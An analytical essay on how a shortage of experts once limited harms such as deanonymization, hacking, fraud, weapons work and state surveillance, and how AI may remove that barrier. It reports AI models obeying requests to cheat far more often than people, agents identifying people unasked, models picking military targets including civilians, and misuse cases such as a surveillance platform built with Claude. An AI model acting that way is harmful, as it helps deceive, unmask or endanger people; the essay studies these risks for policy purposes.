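# How a shortage of experts has limited harm, and what can replace it when AI supplies the expertise

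## What a shortage of experts protected against

Some harmful acts require expert skill. They stay rare when experts are scarce, expensive or unwilling to help, even without laws or security measures to prevent them. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now supply much of that skill to people without training, so this unplanned protection can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

A shortage of skilled investigators protected many people who wrote online under invented names. Researchers have known for decades how little information it takes to identify someone. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, recount the best-known results: zip code, birth date and gender single out 87% of the US population, and a handful of film preferences was enough to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Both the studies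 and the posts were public, yet most pseudonymous accounts stayed pseudonymous. The published methods worked on structured data, such as tables of ratings. Identifying someone from ordinary prose took a skilled investigator hours, and those who could pay for one reserved the effort for high-value targets. Someone complaining about an employer from a throwaway account was therefore fairly safe.

Lermen and colleagues used an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, to identify people from their profiles on the forum Hacker News. They chose 338 users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the identifying details, and gave the agent access to the web. It identified 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and abstained on nearly all the rest. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. The researchers concede that the success rate is probably higher than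 it would be for people in general, since users who link to their own LinkedIn page are not hiding. The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partially redacted interview transcripts published by the AI developer Anthropic, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand. The price matters more than either success rate, because a good investigator would have spotted the same clues and the agent saves the expense of hiring one.

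In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also attribute the past safety of anonymised data to the special expertise and manual checking that re-identification required. Their agents recovered 79.2% of identities from a sparse version of the Netflix data, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. The agents also sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked.

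### The expertise barrier

The *expertise barrier* is the protection that exists because people with the skill to cause a given harm are few, expensive, hard to find or unwilling to help. It tends to exist alongside other protections, which get the credit. Law threatens a penalty after the act. A locked vault keeps out even someone who knows exactly what is inside. Secrecy protects a fact only until somebody publishes it. The expertise barrier can last for decades after publication, because a published method is of little use to a reader who cannot carry it out.

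American telephone history makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of skill. In the middle of the twentieth century AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephones, automated long-distance dialling. The company feared no competitor and openly published how the system worked, including a nearly step-by-step account in its own technical journal (Bruggeman 2026, *Phreaking Politics in Modern America*). Hundreds of hobbyists worked out from this material how to call for free. Then people began to build and sell a small device that did the difficult part for its owner, and by the mid-1970s the *Wall Street Journal* was suggesting that tens of thousands of Americans dabbled in the practice. Cheap transistors and New Left activists, who promoted free calls as a form of protest, also contributed to that growth. But publication alone had produced hundreds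 of users, and the large numbers came only once people could buy a device that replaced the skill.

The same thing later happened in computer security. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier recalls that the seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in half an hour. That was partly bravado, but breaking into systems did take skill then. "Script kiddies" understood little and ran tools that others had written. Schneier therefore distinguishes skill, which a person has to acquire, from ability, which a tool can provide. On this account, a lack of expertise was becoming less of a barrier long before language models existed. But a language model can advise on almost anything, whereas an attack tool does only one job.

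Secrecy and the need for expertise can also protect a system together. In *Levels of Friction* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defines *friction* as any cost in time, money, effort or risk that makes an action less common without making it impossible. He argues that some friction is "load bearing", meaning that a system depends on it. His examples include loopholes that few people know about and that take skill to find. It is hard to tell how much of that protection comes from secrecy and how much from the need for expertise until one of them is gone.

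### Why nobody notices it

The legal scholar Harry Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, gave the most useful account of protections that nobody designed. Following the work of Lawrence Lessig, he starts from four things that regulate conduct: law, markets, social norms, and what he calls structure, the physical and technical limits of the world. All four work by raising costs. Markets charge a price, norms bring disapproval, and structure makes the act itself laborious. Law imposes an expected penalty, which is the chance of detection, times the chance of conviction, times the punishment. Surden gives no general formula, but his account amounts to an inequality. A person acts when

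*b > m + n + pqf + s*

where *b* is the benefit of the act, *m* its price, *n* the social cost, *p* and *q* the chances of detection and conviction, *f* the penalty, and *s* the structural cost. If *s* is large enough, the other terms can all be zero and the conduct will still be rare.

Structural constraints can be explicit or latent. Explicit ones, such as fences and encryption, are designed to keep people out. A *latent structural constraint* is a difficulty that arises from the state of technology and limits conduct though nobody designed it to. Surden's main example is the paper court file. Court records were public and often held social security numbers and financial details, but finding them meant visiting a records office, asking a clerk for the files and reading through thousands of pages, so hardly anyone did it on a large scale. Once courts put searchable records online, people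 could lose this privacy even if the law on access stayed the same.

Policymakers overlook such constraints because, as long as something is limiting unwanted conduct, no one has reason to ask what it is. So the lack of a law against that conduct proves little. A legislature may have considered the matter and chosen to leave people unprotected, or it may never have had to think about it.

Structural constraints are also strong while they last, which makes losing them worse. Surden compares a speed limit with a car whose computer prevents it from going above 100 miles an hour. Drivers can break the speed limit if they are willing to risk a fine, but to go faster than 100 in that car they would have to find a way round the computer. People are therefore less protected when a statute replaces a structural constraint, even if it covers exactly the same conduct.

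Surden is not quite consistent about how fast the protection is lost, describing slow erosion in some places and sudden failure in others. Both can be true under the inequality. The structural cost *s* may shrink for years with no visible effect, so long as it stays above the benefit for nearly everyone. Once it drops below, many people find the act worthwhile at about the same time. For those it used to protect, the result resembles the repeal of a law without a vote. Surden argues that a new rule brought in at that stage therefore continues a protection people already had, and that its supporters can make the political case for it on those terms.

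The old protection was indiscriminate, though. The effort of searching paper files kept out identity thieves and local historians alike. Likewise, a shortage of people who can find flaws in software hampers both attackers and owners who want the flaws fixed. Surden concludes that society should restrain the conduct it knows to be harmful and leave the technology's other uses alone, rather than simply rebuild the old barrier.

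Surden wrote about privacy, and briefly about copyright, so applying his argument to expertise extends it. The extension is small in the unmasking case, because the search cost that protected people was largely the cost of skilled labour. It is larger in other cases, because experts can refuse, and a refusal based on conscience or professional duty is a constraint of norms rather than structure. The expertise barrier was also never close to unbreakable, since a few experts have always been willing to do harm. The rest of his argument applies well, because nobody designed the barrier, few people can see it, and it depends on a cost that technology can cut.

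### What experts know, and what AI adds

Some of an expert's knowledge is explicit, meaning that someone can write it down and a reader can use it. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, skill learned by practice or from other practitioners that written instructions do not fully convey. The online game GeoGuessr, in which players work out where a street-level photograph was taken, offers a harmless example of both. For *GeoRC* (2026), three champion players, including the reigning world champion, explained their reasoning for each picture, citing clues such as lane markings, writing on signs and terrain. A beginner can check each clue and learn from it, so some of the champions' knowledge has become explicit. But reading the list will not make the beginner a champion, because knowing which detail to look at first, and when to distrust it, presumably still takes many rounds of play.

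AI matters here because it can adjust its advice as things go wrong, which a manual cannot do. Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, compares this kind of help to tech support, where someone patiently talks a non-technical person through a fault. How much tacit knowledge AI can pass on this way probably differs a good deal between computer work and work with the hands.

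*Uplift* is the difference AI makes to what a person can achieve, compared with the same person using other available tools. Studies often measure something else. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) compared AI models with 268 people who had little experience of locating photographs, and the models were about twice as accurate at identifying precisely where a photograph was taken. This doesn't measure uplift, because it compares models with people rather than people with and without a model. To measure uplift, researchers would give some of those *novices* (people without training in the field) a model and the others only a search engine, then compare the two groups. The difference could be smaller than the one between models and people if people ignore good advice, or larger if a person and a model correct each other's mistakes.

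Even when a model supplies all the knowledge a task requires, there may be a *remaining barrier*, an obstacle that knowledge doesn't remove. A novice who asks a model how to build a violin will get a decent answer, but will still have to buy seasoned spruce and spend months building the instrument.

### How the idea developed

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, famously warned that new technologies would have fewer barriers to misuse than earlier weapons. He wrote that nuclear weapons had required closely protected information and raw materials that were effectively unobtainable, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use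 of them."

Joy wrote as if knowledge were a single thing that people would simply acquire. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, quotes him at length and in effect corrects him. In biology the materials did become easier to obtain, he writes, but the dangerous work still demands an enormous amount of expertise, and much of the practical know-how can't be found with a search engine. The need for expertise, which Joy had passed over, remained a barrier. Amodei fears that AI will remove it, and with it the tendency for people who have the ability to do harm to lack the motive. His company sells AI models, so he has an interest in their seeming powerful, though this claim also brings the company costs and unwelcome attention.

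David Manheim makes the same point about computer security in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. He observes that most devices and accounts are insecure, but that this rarely matters because no one is trying to break into them. Hacking is expensive, and there are richer or easier targets. He calls such systems "secure-by-apathy". They are safe because attacks are expensive and the targets are worth little. AI changes only the first condition, but when an attempt costs almost nothing, even a target worth very little is worth attacking. As with the throwaway accounts, the people who lose most are then those the shortage of experts had protected best, because they weren't worth an expert's time.

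Others in the field reached similar conclusions. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay on Schneier's blog, warned that AI could turn "rare expertise into commodity capabilities". In *Offense at Scale*, the security firm Irregular described many security programmes as "implicitly calibrated to attacker scarcity". Thomas Ptacek, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), attributed part of past safety to the scarcity of elite attention. In 2025, Manheim still thought the models might not be good enough yet. By the summer of 2026, Schneier reports, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were jointly warning about models that can break into networks on their own.

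Most of these writers assert that the barrier exists but do not measure it. Surden's essay ends with the questions a measurement would need to help answer: which cost a new technology reduces, which unwanted conduct that cost has been limiting, and what else could limit that conduct without restricting good uses. For expertise, that means finding out where the barrier limited harm, how strong it was, how much of it AI removes, and what could replace it.

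Unmasking an anonymous person used to take perhaps a few hours of skilled work, which protected people too unimportant to investigate. AI can now do it for a few dollars, though nobody has measured for what share of careful users this is true. The least settled question is what could serve as a *replacement barrier*, a deliberate measure meant to protect people as scarce expertise once did. Lermen and colleagues note that for structured records, the only defence that generally worked was to withhold the data. For an online forum, that would mean people not posting. *Not Where You Think* (2026) offers a narrower defence for photographs, software that alters a few revealing details before the owner shares the picture. Other tools remove identifying clues from text, but according to *AgentDoxx* (2026), earlier evaluations had tested them only against models that could not search the web.

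## How to recognise a field that relies on scarce experts

A field relies on scarce experts if a harmful act would become more common once the skill for it became easy to acquire, with everything else unchanged. Nobody can observe this directly, because attacks that never happened leave no record. But an investigator can find out whether a shortage of experts could have prevented them. A shortage can prevent attacks in five ways, and each raises a question that ordinary evidence can help answer.

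### Five ways scarcity protects

Sometimes harm is rare because very few people have the skill to cause it. The test is *how many people could do this today without help*. Millions of people could poison someone. As Schneier points out, any doctor could explain how to do it undetected, so a shortage of knowledge can't be what keeps poisoners rare. Few people used to be able to break into a well-defended computer network, so investigators could guess who was responsible. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes people the company caught misusing its AI model, Claude, the sophistication of a cyberattack no longer reliably indicates who carried it out.

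Long training also deters impulsive people, and it may teach those who finish that some uses of the skill are wrong. One sign of this protection is that *everyone who acquires the skill has to spend years among people who could throw them out*. Surgeons have to, but programmers can teach themselves at home, so this protection was always weaker in computer security than in medicine.

Someone who lacks a skill can recruit someone who has it, but recruiting can expose the plan. *Would the person have to tell an outsider what the work is for?* If each outsider has a one in ten chance of reporting the plan, a plotter who needs two outsiders will keep it secret about four times in five, but one who needs ten will do so only about one time in three (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An AI model can reduce the number of outsiders to zero, although the company running the model may then learn of the plan. Organisers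 have also recruited people without telling them much. According to Anthropic, the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

Even willing experts may cost too much to use on small targets. In such a field, *experts already do the harmful thing, but only to rich or important victims*. Examples include unmasking pseudonymous writers and romance fraud, which takes long conversations with each victim. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Human staff could have done the same work, but the operators would have had to pay them for about 2.4 million messages.

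Finally, experts can refuse. *If the first expert asked said no, would the plan end, or would another agree?* Refusal protects best where a project needs many skilled people at once, because a few objectors can then hold it up. Amodei thinks this limits dictators, because they need people to carry out their orders and there are things many people will refuse to do.

### Do people with dangerous skills want to use them?

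The filtering effect of training matters most for attacks meant to kill large numbers of people, because few people want to carry them out. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone capable of releasing a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person would want mass murder only out of pure malice, intense grievance or instability. A "disturbed loner" may want it but lacks the discipline or skill. AI would break the correlation by giving the loner the expert's ability without the education, discipline and career that usually come with it.

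Schneier gives more of the credit to professional ethics. He thinks murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training that gives them their skills also instils a moral code. People who get the ability from a tool are often outsiders, and no profession's rules bind them. A commenter on the essay added that teachers tend to fail students they consider dangerous.

These explanations predict different things. If training changes people, graduates of demanding technical courses should be less violent than similar people who studied something else. If having a good career restrains these graduates, they should become more dangerous when their careers go badly.

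Amodei names several exceptions himself. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had enough skill among its members to obtain and use a nerve agent. Kaczynski's mathematics had little to do with bombs, so his case mainly shows that education and discipline don't rule out murder. He also worked alone, so he had no accomplice to give him away. Ivins's case is more troubling for the argument, because he had the relevant training, a career to lose and colleagues around him. Still, a few famous cases can't settle a claim about rates. Amodei says they are famous because they are so unusual, and checking that would require comparing the backgrounds of violent people with those of the population they came from.

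The social scientists Gambetta and Hertog made such a comparison for Islamist radicals in *Engineers of jihad*. Their original count covered 404 members of violent groups in the Muslim world. Of the 178 whose university subject was known, 78 (44%) had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the countries concerned. Another 23 had studied medicine or science, a share at least as high as among male students in Egypt and Jordan. Of the militants whose education was known, 69% had been to university, at a time when about 12% of young people in the Arab world enrolled.

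This finding is a problem for Schneier's argument. Terrorist engineers are rare, but so are terrorists of every other occupation, and engineers were more common among these militants than their numbers would predict. The figures show no sign that engineering courses instil a moral code. The finding is less of a problem for Amodei's argument, because an engineering degree falls far short of giving someone the ability to cause a plague. Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that the groups had sought out engineers for their technical skill, and most of the attacks used fairly simple technology.

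Their own explanation was that engineering attracts some people with a strong liking for order and clear answers, and that many engineers in the Middle East had worked hard for a prestigious degree only to find that their economies had no suitable jobs for them. Saudi Arabia was the exception. Engineers there found work easily, and only 2 of the 20 Saudi militants whose subject was known had studied engineering. That is a small sample, but Saudi engineers presumably learned much the same professional ethics as Egyptian ones, so the difference fits Amodei's remark about having a lot to lose better than Schneier's about a moral code.

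How much does the correlation matter? Suppose a share *a* of the population has the ability to do some harm, and people with the ability are *r* times as likely as the average person to want to do it. Then a fraction *a × r* of those with the motive also have the ability. If AI gave the ability to everybody, the number of people with both would grow by a factor of

*1 / (a × r)*

If one person in 10,000 has a skill, and experts are as likely as anyone else to have the motive, the factor is 10,000. If experts are only a tenth as likely, as Amodei's argument might suggest, it rises to 100,000. If they are nine times as likely, which is roughly how over-represented engineers were in the sample compared with working men in general, it is still about 1,100. These illustrative figures are exaggerated, since AI will not give everybody the full ability. But they suggest that when a skill is very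 rare, the shortage protects people even if experts are no better than anyone else. Amodei's warning therefore doesn't depend on experts being less likely to have the motive. For a skill as common as medicine, which perhaps one person in 300 has in a rich country, the shortage protects people much less, and safety depends more on the character of doctors.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that AI could make an attack possible without anybody choosing to carry it out. Most individual attackers are disturbed people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. A biological attack might infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular victims and does not suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. Even with an AI model guiding every step, an attack might take months, and most such people may not have the patience.

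He replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none, and people have already used language models in other kinds of attacks. The objection also leaves out ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, who will put in a great deal of time and effort. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk over millions of people and several years.

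The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If *n* people have the ability and each has a probability *p* of making an attempt in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten million people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance, that comes to 63%. But nobody has a good estimate of *p*, and an attempt may fail.

The point about patience also depends on the field. An AI agent can do weeks of computer work while its user does something else, but laboratory work still takes a person's time. The argument about motive matters much less for profitable crimes, because many people want money.

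### When the expert can say no

Refusal is the only mechanism researchers have tested by putting people and AI models in the same position. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, most of which use a die-rolling game. A participant sees ten rolls and reports each result, earning as many cents as the number reported. Reporting a six every time earns the most, and nobody punishes a false report.

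The researchers first studied the people giving the orders, who asked for more cheating when they didn't have to state it explicitly. In an experiment with 597 participants, 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them. When they had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose example data for the machine to learn from, about half did. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

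The researchers then compared human and machine agents by asking 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, some for a person and some for an AI model. They recruited 975 others to act as the human agents, who earned a bonus for following the instructions, so refusing cost them money. Both people and OpenAI's GPT-4 nearly always obeyed honest instructions. When the instructions called for cheating to the maximum, people complied with 42% of requests and GPT-4 with 93%, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

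A version about tax showed the same pattern. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that a 35% tax would go to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 26% of the instructions to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61%.

Köbis and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. It remained when human agents received the instructions written for machines and machines received those written for humans, so the wording did not cause it. People also did not ask machines to cheat much more often than they asked other people. The die game showed no clear difference, and in the tax game people asked machines to declare about 83% of income on average and human agents to declare 85%. Three other models behaved much like GPT-4 in the die game. Reminding the models that dishonesty is unfair had little effect on the newer ones. An explicit ban on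 misreporting, attached to each request, worked best, but someone would have to write one for every task.

The stakes in these games were a few cents, and the human agents were anonymous online workers with no licence or reputation to protect. A lawyer or a chemist facing a serious crime might refuse far more often. The models tested are now several generations old. A refusal rate measures protection only if asking again is difficult or risky. Someone who can approach three people, each with an independent 42% chance of agreeing, has about an 80% chance of finding a willing one. Human refusal is probably effective in serious cases because each approach also risks exposure. A model's refusal doesn't create the same risk unless somebody at the company running it reads the request.

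In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), researchers asked current models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied, and they often targeted civilians. Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reports that about half of the commercial models identified targets at once and almost all did eventually. The tests had no human comparison group. A military analyst would probably also find targets on request, since that is the job, but ideally with more care about civilians.

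Anthropic's misuse report describes a case much closer to Amodei's worry about dictators. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain records, and the consultant had that requirement removed from the part of the system that compiles a file on any phone number. A project of that size would once have needed a team of engineers, and any of them could have objected, resigned or told a journalist. They might not have, since security services have always found engineers. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform runs on models installed locally, so the ban did not stop it.

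### Putting the questions to work

The five questions are easier to answer about a particular act, such as breaking into a small company's accounts, than about a whole field such as cybercrime, where the answers differ from one act to another. A workable procedure has four steps.

1. Name one harmful act, and list everyone whose skill it takes today, including helpers and suppliers.
2. Ask the five questions about each of them, and note which answers rest on evidence and which on guesswork.
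3. Look for a time or place in which the skill was already cheap. If the harm was no more common there, something else was probably preventing it.
4. Suppose that the skill costs nothing, and list what a person would still need.

The third step guards against the most likely mistake, which is to assume that an act is rare because it takes skill, when something else may be keeping it rare. Poisoning is a case where that assumption would be wrong. The case of the telephone hobbyists is a positive result, because free calls spread widely once people could buy a device that did the skilled part.

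Conventional weapons are a good test of the procedure, because Anthropic's report describes six cases in which people used Claude for weapons work or for the buying and intelligence gathering that support it. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the Yemeni case, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours went back to Claude to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

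Of the skilled people on the list, the group seems to have lacked software engineers. Its members already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, as in all the cases of weapons development. Few engineers can write guidance software, and many of them would refuse to work for an armed group or would report the approach, so three of the five mechanisms probably applied. Training filtered out little, because the group was already committed to building weapons. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests and let others through. Even if software had been freely available, the group would still have needed parts, a place to test and a rocket that flew properly, and the project visibly failed at the testing stage.

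The Chinese cases look different. One user, whom Anthropic links to military research institutions, built software for planning attacks on air defences. Another produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval weapon and had Claude review each draft as a hostile critic. Such institutions already have willing experts, so the model mostly saved time and money. The same service can therefore remove a barrier for a small group but only lower costs for a state, which is why the procedure starts with an act and the people needed to carry it out.

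Targeting depends on a different kind of expert, the intelligence analyst who pieces together where someone or something is. Anthropic describes a user with links to Iran who compiled targeting recommendations against US naval forces from publicly accessible data. As with court files before the internet, the information was public, and the obstacle was the work of assembling it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that the company's models could do some military and intelligence tasks that only a small number of highly trained experts could do before. Those tasks were simulations, and the misuse cases are real but have no comparison group, so neither source measures uplift.

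The table applies the procedure to these fields and to the main ones examined later.

| Field | What was scarce | What that prevented | Main mechanism | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasking anonymous writers | Skilled investigators' time | Investigation of ordinary people | Cost of experts' time | Writers who leave few clues |
| Exploit development | People who can find software flaws and use them | Attacks on weak systems of little value | Few people; cost of their time | Turning access into money without getting caught |
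| Fraud | Fluent, persuasive people with hours to spare | Long personal deceptions of ordinary victims | Cost of experts' time | Live contact; moving the money |
| Evasion of regulation | Specialists in the rules | Elaborate evasion by small firms and individuals | Cost of experts' time; refusal | Banks, suppliers and officials who must cooperate |
| Dangerous chemistry and biology | People with advanced training and laboratory experience | Attacks by people with the motive but no training | Few people; long training | Materials, equipment and hands-on work |
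| Conventional weapons | Engineers willing to write weapons software | Guided weapons built by small groups | Few people; refusal; exposure | Hardware and field testing |
| Military targeting | Trained intelligence analysts | Large-scale targeting by weaker forces | Few people; cost of their time | Current information and a weapon that can reach the target |
| State surveillance | Engineers and analysts | Close monitoring of whole populations by poor states | Refusal; cost of experts' time | Access to networks and official records |

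The column on mechanisms is the least certain. Fraud, for instance, was never rare, and low-effort forms of it reached everybody long before language models. The time required limited only patient, personal fraud, and some of that work still takes people. The dating apps mixed roughly one real person with every three AI personas, mainly to handle video calls and other checks that would have exposed the AI personas.

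Evasion of regulation is the most doubtful entry. Lawyers and accountants who know the rules have always been for hire, and a client who could pay could usually find another if one refused. In one of Anthropic's Russian cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft papers for goods blocked by European trade controls. Much of that was clerical work that many people could have done, so it is unclear how much a shortage of expertise had held this buyer back.

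The entry for biology rests more on argument than on cases. The people in Anthropic's five biological examples were working scientists, most with institutional backing, and the company does not claim that they meant harm. They had already been through the training that is supposed to filter people, so their use of Claude is weak evidence of what a novice could do with it.

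## How to measure the barrier as it stood before AI

To work out how much protection AI takes away, an investigator has to know how much there was. Nobody recorded the strength of the expertise barrier directly, but investigators can estimate it roughly from records of how many people had the skill, what those people charged, how often attempts failed, how many plots were discovered because the plotters asked for help, and how many known opportunities went unused. The figures should date from before capable chatbots became common, which in most fields means before 2023. Each measure tends to be inaccurate in a different way, so it is better to use several.

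### Counting experts and pricing their work

The simplest measure is the number of people who could carry out the act unaided. American telephone hobbyists are one of the few groups for which a rough count exists. They grew from hundreds to tens of thousands once a device replaced the skill of making free calls, so the need for skill may have kept out up to 99% of the people who later made them.

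But that count covers only people who made free calls, and leaves out AT&T's own engineers, who could have made them too. Investigators can usually count the people who have used a skill or who hold a qualification, but neither group is the same as the people who could carry out the act. A list of training-camp graduates, for example, would not show what they had learned elsewhere. Two of the 2005 London bombers had trained in Pakistan, but according to the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, that training only added to what they knew from growing up in Britain. They could move around the country and buy what they needed without attracting police attention.

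A count of experts is also a poor measure of the barrier where people already rely on tools for much of the work. Before AI, script kiddies were already using hacking tools written by others. As one would expect in such a field, researchers at the University of Edinburgh describe AI's effect on criminal practices as an evolution rather than a revolution.

The price of an expert's work shows which victims the barrier protects. If a break-in takes $5,000 of skilled labour, the barrier protects everyone from whom a thief expects to get less than that. This method works only where there is a market. There is one for software exploits, but nobody publishes a going rate for help with a biological weapon.

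Job adverts can give a rough idea of scarcity where prices are missing. ReliaQuest's *Cybercrime Is Hiring* tracked posts on criminal forums and found that posts about people who could deceive victims in English more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Recruiters wrote 87% of them, which suggests that the skill was hard to find. ReliaQuest sells security services, and some of the posts may come from police officers or swindlers. Fluent chatbots were also already common by then, so the posts can't serve as a baseline from before AI, but they suggest that chatbots had not yet ended this shortage.

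Even a price that was actually paid may cover more than skill. In the autumn of 2016, Brandon Glover and Vasile Mereacre stole the data of 57 million users and drivers of the ride-hailing company Uber and demanded money to delete it. Uber's programme for rewarding people who reported security flaws normally paid $10,000 at most, but Uber paid these two $100,000. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Summons in a Criminal Case* (2020), issued to Uber's security chief, includes an affidavit in which an FBI agent reports that the size of the payment surprised Glover until he learned that Uber had suffered an earlier breach and badly wanted to keep the new one quiet. The $100,000 was therefore mostly payment for silence, which makes it a poor measure of the price of the skill needed to break into Uber.

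### Failed attempts and exposed plots

Failures show which skills people lack in practice. The political scientist Michael Kenney did field research on the 2004 Madrid train bombings and the 2005 London attacks. In the National Institute of Justice's *How Terrorists Learn*, he concludes that the planning and execution were full of basic mistakes and "sheer sloppiness". Militants got traffic tickets, behaved suspiciously when police officers questioned them and travelled together during missions. Kenney also points out that groups that prefer suicide attacks have trouble improving, because the people who gain the experience die.

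Written instructions did not solve this problem. An article from the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs notes that manuals and training camps can teach bomb making and weapons handling, but that terrorists also rely on tacit knowledge. The private intelligence firm RANE (2006) saw the same gap in jihadist manuals, which told readers what to find out about a target but not how to do so unnoticed. RANE thought poor tradecraft had caused the jihadists at least as much trouble as infiltration by intelligence services.

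Early attacks with AI show a similar pattern. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), an AI agent in one extortion case rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds but may have made up the Bitcoin address for the ransom. Recording the step at which each attempt failed is therefore useful, because a single overall rate would hide that the attackers did one part of the job well and another badly.

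Kenney's cases also show that attackers can make frequent mistakes without failing often. The Madrid and London attacks killed more than 240 people.

Errors in a failure rate usually come from attempts that nobody knows about, and whether the rate is too high or too low depends on the field. A successful bombing becomes widely known, while a would-be bomber who gives up leaves no record, so the known failure rate for bombings is probably too low. For data theft, the known failure rate can be too high, because the victim of a successful theft may not notice it or may want to hide it. The Uber breach, for example, stayed hidden for over a year, as the appeals judge McKeown recounts in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). A study of successful break-ins published in the summer of 2017 would have missed it, although it was one of the largest.

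A failure rate also has to be read alongside what each failure costs the attacker, in money or otherwise. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes criminals who had an AI agent try to break into companies. They knew so little about security that they left their own system open to researchers. The agent failed about nine times in ten, but at $4.17 a target, each success cost them only about $50. The same failure rate is a much stronger barrier to a bomber, who will probably be dead or in prison long before the tenth attempt.

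Another useful figure is the share of plots exposed by a request for help, counting only plots in which somebody made one. Good figures for a whole class of crime are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from single cases.

*Former Uber security chief details hunt for hackers behind 2016 data breach*, a Courthouse News report on the security chief's trial, includes an investigator's account of how Uber identified Glover, one of the hackers. In February 2015, Glover had offered a reward on a hacker forum to anyone who could crack a password for him. The public record of that payment led the investigators to his email address and name.

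Glover and Mereacre had also sought help with the Uber theft. According to *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), they gave Uber credentials to a "technically proficient hacker", who found the valuable files. They promised him part of the money and never told Uber about him. Glover was exposed by an old request about something else, and this far more incriminating one apparently did him no harm.

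Investigators mostly know about plots that somebody exposed, so the share exposed through helpers will tend to look too high. If police officers pose as helpers, that share also partly reflects how hard the police are working. It leaves out everyone who gave up because they had nobody safe to ask, and they may be the largest group.

### Opportunities nobody used

Some crimes are rare even though the opportunities for them are plentiful and well known. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year. If users were only as safe as their weakest point, far more of them would be victims. Florêncio and Herley propose that someone who attacks large numbers of people has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but learning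 the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

The condition for a profitable mass attack is

*v × g > c*

where *v* is the share of targets on which it works, *g* the average gain from a success, and *c* the cost of trying one target. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dog's name opens one account in 1,000 and that a success brings in $500. The attack then earns 50 cents per target on average. If finding each name takes $5 of somebody's time, the attacker loses $4.50 on every person. Even the people whose accounts would have opened are safe, because the attacker can't tell in advance who they are. If software can find the name for ten cents, the same attack becomes profitable, although nobody's account has become any weaker. A large stock of unused opportunities therefore suggests that something made them too expensive to use, and skilled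 labour is one candidate.

Sanabria takes the Uber breach as the classic example. On his account, Glover and Mereacre hired a programmer to write a script that tried leaked passwords on GitHub, a site where developers store code. This gave them over 100,000 working credentials. They ranked the organisations these belonged to by website popularity, and Uber came first. He writes that they had time to use only one other set before their arrest, leaving 99.997% unused.

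Other sources support the outline of Sanabria's account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Plead Guilty to Uber and Lynda.com Hacks* mentions a custom-built tool for checking GitHub accounts. But the figure of 100,000 working credentials rests on Sanabria's word, because neither the FBI affidavit nor the prosecutors' statement on the guilty pleas gives a number. The closest figure in either is the more than 90,000 user accounts the pair took from the training site Lynda.com, but those were stolen records, not a means of getting into other companies.

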